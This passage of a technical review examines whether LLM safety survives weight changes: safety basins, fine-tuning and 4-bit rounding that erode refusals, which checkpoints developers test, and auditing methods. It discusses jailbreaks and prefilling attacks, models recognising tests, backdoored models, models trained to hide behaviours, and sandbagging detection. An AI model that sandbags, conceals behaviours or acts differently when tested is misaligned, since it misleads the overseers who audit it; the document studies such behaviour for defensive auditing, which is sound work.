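Chen and colleagues compared random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions, all scaled to the same length. They found the worst-case direction by repeatedly adjusting a change to the weights to do as much damage as possible. Even a short move in that direction destroyed every ability they tested, while scores stayed flat under moderate random noise.

Such a direction can exist without affecting the results for random noise. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so noise hardly moves the model along that direction.

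To test fine-tuning directions, Chen and colleagues subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of a fine-tuned version and moved the original model by different amounts along that line. One version was Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which Qwen's developers had trained further on data that Chen and colleagues take to be similar to the original data. In that direction, the model kept refusing harmful requests about as far out as it did under random noise. The flat region was narrower and had steeper sides in the direction of a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers that differs more from the original data. In the direction of a model fine-tuned on harmful requests, refusals collapsed quickly, but performance in mathematics, general knowledge and programming held up about as well as under noise.

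Chen and colleagues also compared the directions in which training on insecure code and on secure code would first move the model. General knowledge held up about equally well in both directions, but refusals failed much sooner in the insecure one. They offer this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, but it is partial at best, because they measured refusals of harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment consists of harmful answers to innocent questions.

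### The length of real updates

Chen and colleagues also measured how far apart several real models are. For comparison, random noise with a sigma of 0.003 across 7.6 billion weights has a length of about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or 260. (They round to seven billion weights and get 251.)

| Starting model | Other model | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Fine-tuned on harmful requests | 0.07 |
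| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Fine-tuned on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Qwen2.5-7B base model | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek's distilled version | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common kinds of fine-tuning stay inside the basin, and that this verifies their claim that such fine-tuning preserves abilities. DeepSeek's version is an exception by their own measure, since its distance from the chat model is 359 and the length of the noise is only 251. The base model is a bigger problem for their argument. It lies only 26 from the chat model, about a tenth of the length of the noise, yet they left base models out of their tests because, they say, such models cannot hold a conversation.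 Qwen2.5-7B-1M is a working chatbot but lies almost six times as far from the chat model, so any sphere around the chat model that includes it also includes the base model.

### A guarantee for every direction

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do, whatever its direction. They adapt randomised smoothing, a technique that other researchers developed to protect classifiers against altered inputs. Let p be the average score of copies of the original model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to their weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the average score of noisy copies of the new model is at least

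Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |Δ|/σ)

Here |Δ| is the length of the move, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, the paper gives p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. A move of 0.003 reduces this by 1, to 0.28, so the guaranteed score is Φ(0.28), or 61%. The guarantee falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004, and to 2% at 0.01, which the paper lists as the size of the "guaranteed region".

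The model tolerates noise of length 260, although the guarantee has fallen to one half at 0.004. These figures are compatible because the noise typically moves the model by just 0.003 in any single direction chosen beforehand. Its total length is large only because it has 7.6 billion components.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests until it has moved 0.00384 in one direction, and movement in other directions has no effect. That distance is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, so noise moves the model past the threshold 10% of the time and it still refuses with probability p = 0.9, even though every noise vector has a length of about 260. If fine-tuning then moves the model by 0.00384 in the critical direction, the model sits exactly at the threshold, and noise moves it past half the time. The formula gives the exact answer for this model, so nobody could prove a stronger guarantee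 from p and σ alone.

The guarantee covers only the average over noisy copies. If fine-tuning moves the model in the example by 0.00385, its noisy copies still refuse about half the time, but the fine-tuned model itself never does. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to add fresh noise to the weights for each request. Chen and colleagues also prove that a single noisy copy usually scores close to the average, provided there is a limit on how fast the score can change as the weights move. A score that counts right and wrong answers has no such limit, because it jumps whenever an answer changes.

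Every model in the table has also moved too far for the guarantee to be useful. Even the shortest move, 0.07, is 24 times σ, so the guaranteed score is practically zero. With the σ of 0.03 that the paper gives elsewhere, the guaranteed score would be 14%. To guarantee a score of 50% after the shorter Alpaca run, the model would need to score 90% under noise with a σ of about 0.2, but a σ of 0.006 already reduced its programming score to zero. Chen and colleagues accept that ordinary fine-tuning goes well beyond the guaranteed region, and they say it is relatively safe because it does not move the model in the worst direction.

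### Safety basins and VISAGE

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the weights of four chat models, scaling each change to the size of the layer, and measured the share of 80 harmful requests that the models failed to refuse. This attack success rate stayed near its original level until the changes reached a certain size, then jumped, almost like a step. They named the region where the rate stayed flat the "safety basin".

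Peng and colleagues summarised this in one number, the VISAGE score. They subtracted the attack success rate, in per cent, from 100 and averaged the result over random changes to the weights of up to half the weights' size. A model that refused everything throughout that range would score 100. With their default system prompts (the instructions that come before a user's message), LLaMA-2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.

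VISAGE does not reliably measure a basin's width, because its formula, read literally, leaves out every point where all the attacks succeed. Suppose one model refuses everything until the change reaches 10% of the weights' size, another until it reaches 40%, and both answer everything beyond those points. The second basin is four times as wide, but both models score 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest that future work measure width separately.

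The score also depends on the prompt. Removing the default system prompt from one Mistral model reduced its score from 74 to 21, although the weights were the same. Four of six jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) written for LLaMA-2 worked on the original model, but some copies with slightly altered weights resisted them much better. Presumably the attackers had fitted their prompts to the original's exact weights.

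### Does VISAGE predict safety after fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues designed VISAGE to predict, before fine-tuning, how well a model's refusals would survive it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, then tested both on 520 harmful requests. LLaMA-2, which had the higher VISAGE score, failed to refuse 85%, 90% and 95% of them, compared with 89%, 94% and 97% for Vicuna. The order matches the prediction, but the gaps are at most four points, and both models lost nearly all their refusals. With only two models, a measure with no predictive value would still rank them correctly half the time.

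A later comparison had the opposite result. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured VISAGE scores of 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned both models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a harmless set of instructions and answers. Despite its higher score, Qwen had an attack success rate of 12.7% afterwards, compared with 9.8% for LLaMA. Qwen also did worse when they chose the 3,000 examples in two other ways. However, they set the range of random changes separately for each model, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

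Peng and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning leaves safety intact as long as the model stays in the basin. If the basin is the set of weights at which the model is safe, this is true by definition. To make a useful prediction from it, we would need to know how far the basin extends in the direction of fine-tuning, and its extent in random directions is a poor guide to that.

### Training for a wider basin

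Chen and colleagues argue that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is supposed to improve a model and noise is not. Their own experiments on the small GPT-2 models described earlier, which have 127 million weights, contradict this when noise and fine-tuning move the weights the same distance. Random noise of length about 390 raised the ordinary model's loss on web text to 7.41. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it to the same level after moving the weights 3.9, about a hundredth of the distance.

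A weaker claim could still hold, namely that models tolerating more noise also lose less in fine-tuning. This was tested by fine-tuning the ordinary model trained with AdamW, the model trained with noise at every step, and models trained by sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss and trains the model to withstand it. The table shows loss on web text, where lower is better.

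| Training method | Before any change | Random noise, length 390 | Alpaca, length 1.1 | Alpaca, length 3.9 | C4 (another web collection), length 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 3.13 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| SAM, weaker setting | 3.06 | 6.62 | 3.72 | 9.10 | 8.64 |
| Noise at every step | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.31 | 4.95 | 6.69 |

Training with noise helped a great deal when fine-tuning moved the model far, but the ordinary model was still ahead after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which was a shorter move. The SAM model tolerated random noise better than the ordinary one but lost more in fine-tuning, so the "strict correspondence" that Chen and colleagues report between tolerance to noise and tolerance to fine-tuning does not always hold.

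In a longer training run, the noise-trained model's loss rose from 2.97 to 3.37 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, while the ordinary model's rose from 2.94 to 3.49. Both models learned the new task at nearly the same rate. Before fine-tuning, the noise-trained model was two to three points worse than the ordinary model on two of six benchmarks, about six points better on one, and about the same on the other three. Noise training therefore seems to do little harm to the model's abilities, but these are tiny models with no safety training, and the experiment measured general language ability instead of refusals.

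Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, apply the worst-case approach to safety training. They found that changing fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in its alignment loss, which measures how well the model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones. Their method trains the model to keep these preferences under small adversarial changes to the most important 1% of neurons. They report safer behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of prompt and after training on mislabelled preferences. Neither test measures how well the safety would survive fine-tuning on a new task.

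### An uneven basin

Searching for the worst direction takes a lot of computation, but developers who have both a base model and its chat version can calculate one important direction by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, call this the alignment direction. They measured how far a model could move along it before safety failed, then did the same for the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far in the alignment direction as in the harmful one, Qwen-2 44 times as far and Gemma-2 67 times as far. On this evidence, the safety basin is long and narrow rather than round.

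They also found that harmful fine-tuning is almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006, and they treat movement at right angles as the dangerous kind. This overstates the finding, because random directions were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.008, and random changes do little harm to models. The small cosine does show that harmful fine-tuning leaves the basin in a different direction instead of reversing alignment training, which would give a cosine near −1.

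*AsFT* is also the name of their method, which adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

λ · |Δ⊥|²

where Δ⊥ is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength. They tested it on data in which one example in ten was harmful. For Llama-2-7B, averaged over four tasks, harmful answers fell from 35.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.9%, and the average task score rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. Protection was weaker for Llama-3-8B, which still gave harmful answers 15.2% of the time, down from 73.6%.

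The benefit may come partly from keeping the whole update small, because the penalty applies to movement at right angles to the alignment direction, which makes up nearly all of a typical update. When Yang and colleagues instead penalised movement along the alignment direction, harmful answers stayed common. But that penalty leaves almost every direction free, so it would probably fail whether the benefit comes from the choice of direction or the size of the update. Comparing the method with a plain penalty on the length of the update would distinguish between these explanations.

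### Several fine-tunes in a row

A model that remains safe after one round of fine-tuning might not remain safe after four. In *Continual Safety Alignment*, Bach and colleagues trained adapters for three chat models on four harmless datasets in turn: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the attack success rate was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B.

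These averages cannot show that each round of fine-tuning moved the model steadily closer to a change in behaviour, and the rates varied widely from stage to stage. The order of the datasets also mattered. When LLaMA-3.1-8B was trained on a random fifth of the data, its attack success rate was 31.9% in the original order and 7.8% when the medical questions came before the mathematics. The order would matter much less if each dataset simply added its own amount of damage.

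Bach and colleagues traced much of the damage to particular training examples. They calculated each example's gradient, whose size shows how strongly training on that example would change the weights. In Dolly, the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with mid-sized gradients. Many were harmless classification questions with one correct label. A chat model usually gives longer replies, so a bare label is an unlikely answer and produces a large gradient.

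Their remedy is to keep only the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2%, while average task accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.9%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 44.2% to 18.3% and accuracy barely changed. Training took about 50% longer. Choosing the smallest gradients instead protected refusals even better, but reduced task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

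Two of the paper's comparisons help explain the result. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a random fifth of the data still gave an attack success rate of 31.1%, and capping the size of each gradient while training on every example gave 31.2%. Neither using less data nor taking smaller steps was enough, which again suggests that the direction in which the weights move matters more than the distance.

### Restoring a fine-tuned model

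The methods so far act during training, but Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair a model afterwards. They start from the idea that fine-tuning displaces safe behaviour without erasing it. In six models, losses on a set of harmful texts before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.77 to 0.995. On ordinary instructions, the correlations were mostly close to zero.

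A high correlation between the old and new losses is weak evidence that the model is still safe, because shifting all the losses equally doesn't change the correlation. If the average loss per token on three harmful texts fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 5, 6 and 7, the correlation would be 1. But a drop of 3 means that the model typically gives each token about 20 times its former probability.

The repair does not depend on this argument. It looks for a change that raises the loss on harmful examples while hardly raising it on the task the model has just learned. The basic formula is

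Δ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H describes how steeply the task loss curves in each direction. If the task loss curves 100 times as steeply in one direction as in another, and g is the same in both, the update moves 100 times less in the steep direction. It therefore changes the model mostly where the task loss is flat. In other words, the method uses the fact that the low-loss region for the new task contains both models that refuse harmful requests and models that don't.

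The table shows the effect on three models fine-tuned on Dolly. The task loss is the loss on Dolly's test examples.

| Model | Harmful responses: original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Task loss after fine-tuning | Task loss after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

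The repaired Qwen model also had a VISAGE score of 56.1, compared with 21.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. So the repair seems to have moved the model into a region of safer weights rather than to an isolated safe point.

### Which properties lasted?

Whether a model kept refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning depended mostly on the data. A few harmful examples removed nearly all refusals. But when Peng and colleagues combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, the attack success rate was only 0.2% for LLaMA-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna, even though this training made twice as many passes through the data. Further training by Qwen's own developers preserved refusals well. Harmless data from other sources usually left most refusals in place but made harmful answers many times more common.

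Truthfulness also declined under harmless fine-tuning, though less sharply. Training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly reduced its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 45.5% to 39.0%. The method used to repair its refusals brought the score back up to 43.6%, although it was not designed to improve truthfulness.

Fine-tuning often damaged general abilities less than safety, so a benchmark of ability can miss a loss of safety. The same training on Dolly barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (51.2% compared with 52.0%). Specific skills could still decline sharply. In Bach and colleagues' sequence of four datasets, ordinary training on medical questions reduced Qwen3-4B's score in school mathematics from 76.6% to 44.1%. With the examples they selected, it fell only from 69.9% to 67.4%.

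These tests cover refusals, factual accuracy and skills, so they don't show whether a tendency to deceive users, or a willingness to accept correction, would last equally well. Even for refusals, a repaired model can pass the usual test without regaining its original behaviour. The repaired Llama-3.1-8B answered only 3.0% of plain harmful requests. But Bach and colleagues found that an attack that supplies the first few words of the reply succeeded 63.0% of the time on the repaired model, compared with 47.4% on the original chat model and 78.4% on the fine-tuned model before repair.

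## Should an audit test the released weights or their neighbourhood?

A safety test scores one weight vector on chosen inputs, using particular software and hardware. The result supports a claim about those weights on similar inputs and under similar settings. The model people use often differs in at least one of these respects. Chatbots that run on a phone or laptop usually have their weights rounded to 4 bits. Data centres run the same weights on different hardware, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Developers sometimes continue training after outside testers have finished. Customers then fine-tune the models they receive. *Watch the Weights* (2025) counts more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by July 2025.

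Even an audit of the exact released weights is limited by its test inputs, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of automated audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for this. Anthropic defines such a score as meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved. Testing nearby weights would not help much, since a slightly altered copy can presumably recognise a test too.

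### Rounding to fewer bits

A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of 16 values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights. If the weights in a group run from −0.03 to 0.03, the 16 values are 0.004 apart, and a weight of 0.0113 becomes 0.010. The rounding errors in that group have a standard deviation of about 0.0012, close to the noise level at which Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark scores stayed steady. If only the size of a change mattered, 4-bit rounding should be nearly harmless.

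In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it was not. They sent harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after several changes, and counted successful attacks in three ways: with the HarmBench classifier, with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the reply opened with a stock refusal. They measured general damage to the model by its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

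| Change to the model | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weights and intermediate values rounded to 4 bits | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

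Even the weakest noise raised perplexity more than rounding the weights did, but it raised attack success less than half as much on every measure. Rounding seems to have harmed this model's refusals out of proportion to its effect on general performance. But Liu and colleagues did not match the noise to the size of the rounding error, so their results cannot separate the effect of the change's size from the effect of its direction.

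Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, did match them, in three chat models with three to four billion weights. (Quantization means rounding the weights.) In one test, the model continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. In the other, it responded to 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening.

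Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. When its reply was started for it with a compliant opening, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an automatic judge. The rise was larger by human labels, at 19.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from 6 to 33 and Kaya was the only annotator. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts at 4 bits (34.8%, down from 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks (about 15%, up from 9.5%). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

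Kaya then built copies whose weights had moved as far as 4-bit rounding moves them, but in other directions. Kaya shuffled the rounding errors within each group of 64 weights in some copies, replaced them with Gaussian noise in others, and reversed the sign of every error in one. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points. AWQ and Q4_K_M are other common ways of rounding to about 4 bits.

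| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random changes of the same size | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit errors with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by three or four points, so neither sign reversal on its own is clearly different from zero. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by the size of the weight change alone. When Kaya scaled the real rounding error from −1 to 2 times its normal size, behaviour changed almost in proportion, by 4.6 points per unit for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. The real rounding error moved each model's weights in a direction that affected behaviour, while random changes of the same size mostly did not.

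General quality, measured by average loss on harmless replies, was a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour had changed. At half the normal rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B complied 5.8 points less often, but its loss rose by only 0.005. MXFP4 raised the loss more than any other format, yet Qwen's behaviour in the compliant-start test did not change.

Other audits also found that the effects of rounding vary. Kaya cites *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), which compared 66 rounded models and found no method that was consistently safest. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), also cited by Kaya, some builds changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M build changed them by more than 3. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured refusals of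 unethical medical requests in five models at three levels of precision. Two models lost a substantial share of their refusals at 4 bits, but refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models, a larger difference than any effect of rounding.

All these results concern ordinary rounding, but someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well as published and badly after rounding.

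### The same weights on different machines

Two computers running identical weights can produce different text. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. The order can depend on the type and number of processors and on how many users' requests the server handles together. A server therefore only approximately computes the function that the weights define mathematically.

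*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token fluctuates between such set-ups. The fluctuation was roughly five to eleven times as large in BF16 as in FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits. A small fluctuation can change a word when two tokens are nearly tied, and the rest of the reply then continues from the new word. The change often doesn't affect the score, for example when "that" replaces "the".

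*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same benchmark, even though the software always picked the most probable token. Specially written software can prevent this by making every run identical. Kaya's set-up gave exactly the same text in all 100 repeated replies for each of two models.

In Kaya's compliant-start test, rounding to 8 bits altered most replies and changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but the changes went both ways and the overall rates stayed about the same. One harmful reply that appears only after a change of hardware or format is therefore weak evidence that the change made the model less safe, and an auditor needs to compare rates over many prompts.

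*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that uses numerical differences between outputs to detect when a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version. An outside auditor could use a similar check to find out whether the tested build is still in service.

### Which checkpoint do developers test?

Developers publish a model card with most new models to report their safety tests. Recent cards mostly cover the released checkpoint, but not for every test. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), all evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint". In the company's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), evaluations used the final deployed checkpoint by default. However, xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot to test the refusal policy, so their results and the company's own come from different weights.

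Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, such as filters on dangerous biology requests. The tests used the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

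The summary of the risk section states that all its evaluations ran on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But according to the detailed account of the biology and chemistry tests, several automated scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the experts who probed the model by hand generally used an "earlier (but representative)" snapshot of this kind. In effect, Anthropic chose to test one neighbour of the released weights, on the grounds that refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This is reasonable for measuring capability, especially if somebody might later remove the refusals, but it is little evidence of how often the released model refuses.

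A test can also use the right weights in a different system. OpenAI ran the evaluations in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also covers agent tests without the extra safeguards used in production. These results probably overstate the risk to ordinary users, as long as the safeguards work. Tests can understate the risk when the deployed system is more capable than the tested one. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. If Pro only spends more computation on each answer, the two might share the same weights, and testing Thinking would then have satisfied a rule that developers must test the released weights.

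Developers sometimes argue explicitly that a result carries over from one checkpoint to the next. OpenAI's card for o1, an older model, reposted as *Scope of testing*, lists both a near-final checkpoint and a release checkpoint. OpenAI judged that earlier test results still applied because the later training was incremental and mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formats. This claim about a region of weight space may well have been right, but the fine-tuning results give reason to check it, since even harmless training on short answers can weaken refusals.

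### What 44 noisy copies can show

Instead of arguing that nearby weights behave alike, an auditor can sample some. Suppose the auditor adds random noise to a model's weights n times, tests each copy, and finds no failures. If a fraction q of all such perturbations is safe, the probability of this result is qⁿ. With q = 0.9, it is 1.08% for 43 copies and 0.97% for 44. So 44 copies without a failure support the claim, at 99% confidence, that at least 90% of such perturbations are safe. (The bound that Chen and colleagues used needs 51 copies because it divides the 1% allowance for error between a lower and an upper limit.)

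This result takes few tests, but it still allows one perturbation in ten to be unsafe. To support a 99% claim, the auditor would need to test 459 copies without a failure. If one copy fails, the number needed for the 90% claim rises from 44 to 64.

The calculation also assumes a clear rule for what counts as a failure. Kaya's six random versions of Llama-3.2-3B changed compliance with jailbreak prompts by −7.3, −1.0, −6.0, +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 points. If any change of more than five points counts as a failure, three of the six fail. If only a rise of more than five points counts, one does. Each figure has a sampling error of a few points, so a strict rule would fail some versions by chance.

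Rare directions are a bigger problem. If one random perturbation in a thousand were dangerous, a test of 44 copies would miss the danger about 96% of the time. Testing random copies also gives no information about a direction that someone chose deliberately or that an algorithm produced from the weights or the data. Standard 4-bit rounding changed Llama's compliance more than any of the six random versions did, so an auditor who had tested only random copies would have underestimated its effect.

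Averaging safety over noisy copies, as the VISAGE score does, has the same limitation. The smoothing guarantee does cover every direction, but its radius is too small to include real fine-tuned models. Random copies are best for testing the effects of random damage, such as hardware faults or unsystematic numerical error.

### Looking along the update

An auditor who has the weights from before and after a round of training can search in a more promising direction, along the change between them. Soligo and colleagues enlarged a fine-tuning update in this way, and broad misalignment appeared in models that had passed the usual questions. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* similarly exaggerates the difference between the scores that the models before and after training give each possible next token, so an auditor needs far fewer samples to find a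 behaviour that the update made slightly more likely.

Enlarging an update can also break the model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) scaled publicly released updates to 1.5 times their size and measured how much of the benchmark gain remained. Updates smaller than 1% of the original weights kept at least half their gain and larger ones lost more than half, with one exception among the eight cases. The researchers found this rule after seeing the results, so it would probably fit new cases less well. Still, if a model gives strange answers after a large update is enlarged, the auditor should check whether it can still do ordinary tasks before calling it misaligned.

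Other methods simplify the update instead. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. A related post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, tests this on models from AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. These models were also trained not to confess. With the reduced update, they kept the hidden behaviour but lost the training against confessing it. Presumably the two kinds of training had changed the weights in different directions, and the hidden behaviour accounted for the larger change. The effects of a developer's ordinary training might not separate as cleanly.

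*Watch the Weights* uses the strongest directions as an alarm while the model is running. The paper reports that the method caught a median of 100% of trigger uses in language models with a backdoor (a secret trigger for unusual behaviour). It also caught 91.0% of questions about material that a model had been trained to forget, with few false alarms in either case.

An auditor can also compare an update with a known bad direction. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* constructs an "evil" direction in weight space and gives preliminary evidence that an update's similarity to it can reveal emergent misalignment. In a post on the same work, the researchers suggest that such methods work because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that behaviour responds almost linearly. Kaya's results with scaled rounding errors fit this explanation, at least over the range tested.

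All these methods need both the original weights and the new ones. A developer has both, as does anyone who audits a public fine-tune of a public model, but an outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither.

### Adding noise to find hidden ability

A model that deliberately does badly on a test is sandbagging. If it can do the task but has learned to hold back, adding noise to its weights might disrupt that restraint before it damages the ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed testing for this by adding increasing amounts of noise to the weights, scoring each copy, and looking for unusual improvements. In one setting, Mistral Large underperformed on school mathematics problems without being explicitly told to, and the noise completely restored its score. Tice and colleagues expected only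 some draws of noise to work, so the auditor has to try several.

The method did less well in a later paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested it on models that performed normally when given a password and underperformed otherwise. The researchers added noise through low-rank adapters and calculated an improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. Noise sometimes raised the models' scores when they were sandbagging, but it also raised their scores after the password had unlocked them, often by only slightly less. The researchers concluded that the method was unreliable and could not distinguish a sandbagging model from an honest one whose abilities the test had failed to draw out.

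The ratio can raise false alarms partly because it uses the best of several scores, which luck inflates. For an honest model that gets 60% on 200 questions, the best of ten independent scores would give a ratio of about 1.09 even if noise made no real difference. Fresh questions would remove this bias but not the other false alarms. For example, Gan and Isola's noisy copies of ordinary models improved on school mathematics largely by putting their answers in the required format.

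Fine-tuning may be a better probe than noise because it moves the weights towards the suspected behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a limited share of a model's weights on examples of that behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster than one that doesn't. The researchers tested a range of language models, including some not trained to show a hidden behaviour, and found that the share of weights trained was critical for reliable identification. The method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour in advance.

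### Which weights should an audit cover?

The argument for testing the exact deployed weights is that users interact only with those weights. A bad result from a noisy copy or an enlarged update may describe a model nobody will run. Testing the actual build also catches effects that no general measure predicts, such as the opposite shifts in Kaya's two models. Kaya recommends comparing each 4-bit build with its original on the same prompts, and including an 8-bit build to show how much the verdicts change without a meaningful cause.

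The drawback is that every build needs a new test, and a precise test needs many prompts. Kaya measured Llama's 10.3-point drop to within about four points either way with 400 jailbreak prompts. Narrowing that margin to two points would take about 1,500 prompts. A popular open model may have dozens of rounded versions and thousands of fine-tuned ones.

Testing a region might let one audit cover many later versions, and it is the only way to learn about a change before somebody makes it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model's answers cannot certify its behaviour after an update, so certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the updated model. But sampling the region by running Kaya's 562 requests on 44 noisy copies would take 24,728 replies, and the result would still not cover rounding or fine-tuning. The same number of replies would be enough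 to test 44 real builds.

For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the exact build is therefore the right thing to test, on the hardware and with the safeguards that customers will get. The developer controls nearly every later change and can repeat the test after each one. When the weights are public, nobody can test every version in advance. The most useful neighbours to test are then probably the popular 4-bit builds and a few fine-tunes on common kinds of data. Enlarged updates or brief fine-tuning can also help search for particular hidden behaviours. Random copies are the lowest priority because very few people will ever run one.

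## When do two sets of weights count as the same model?

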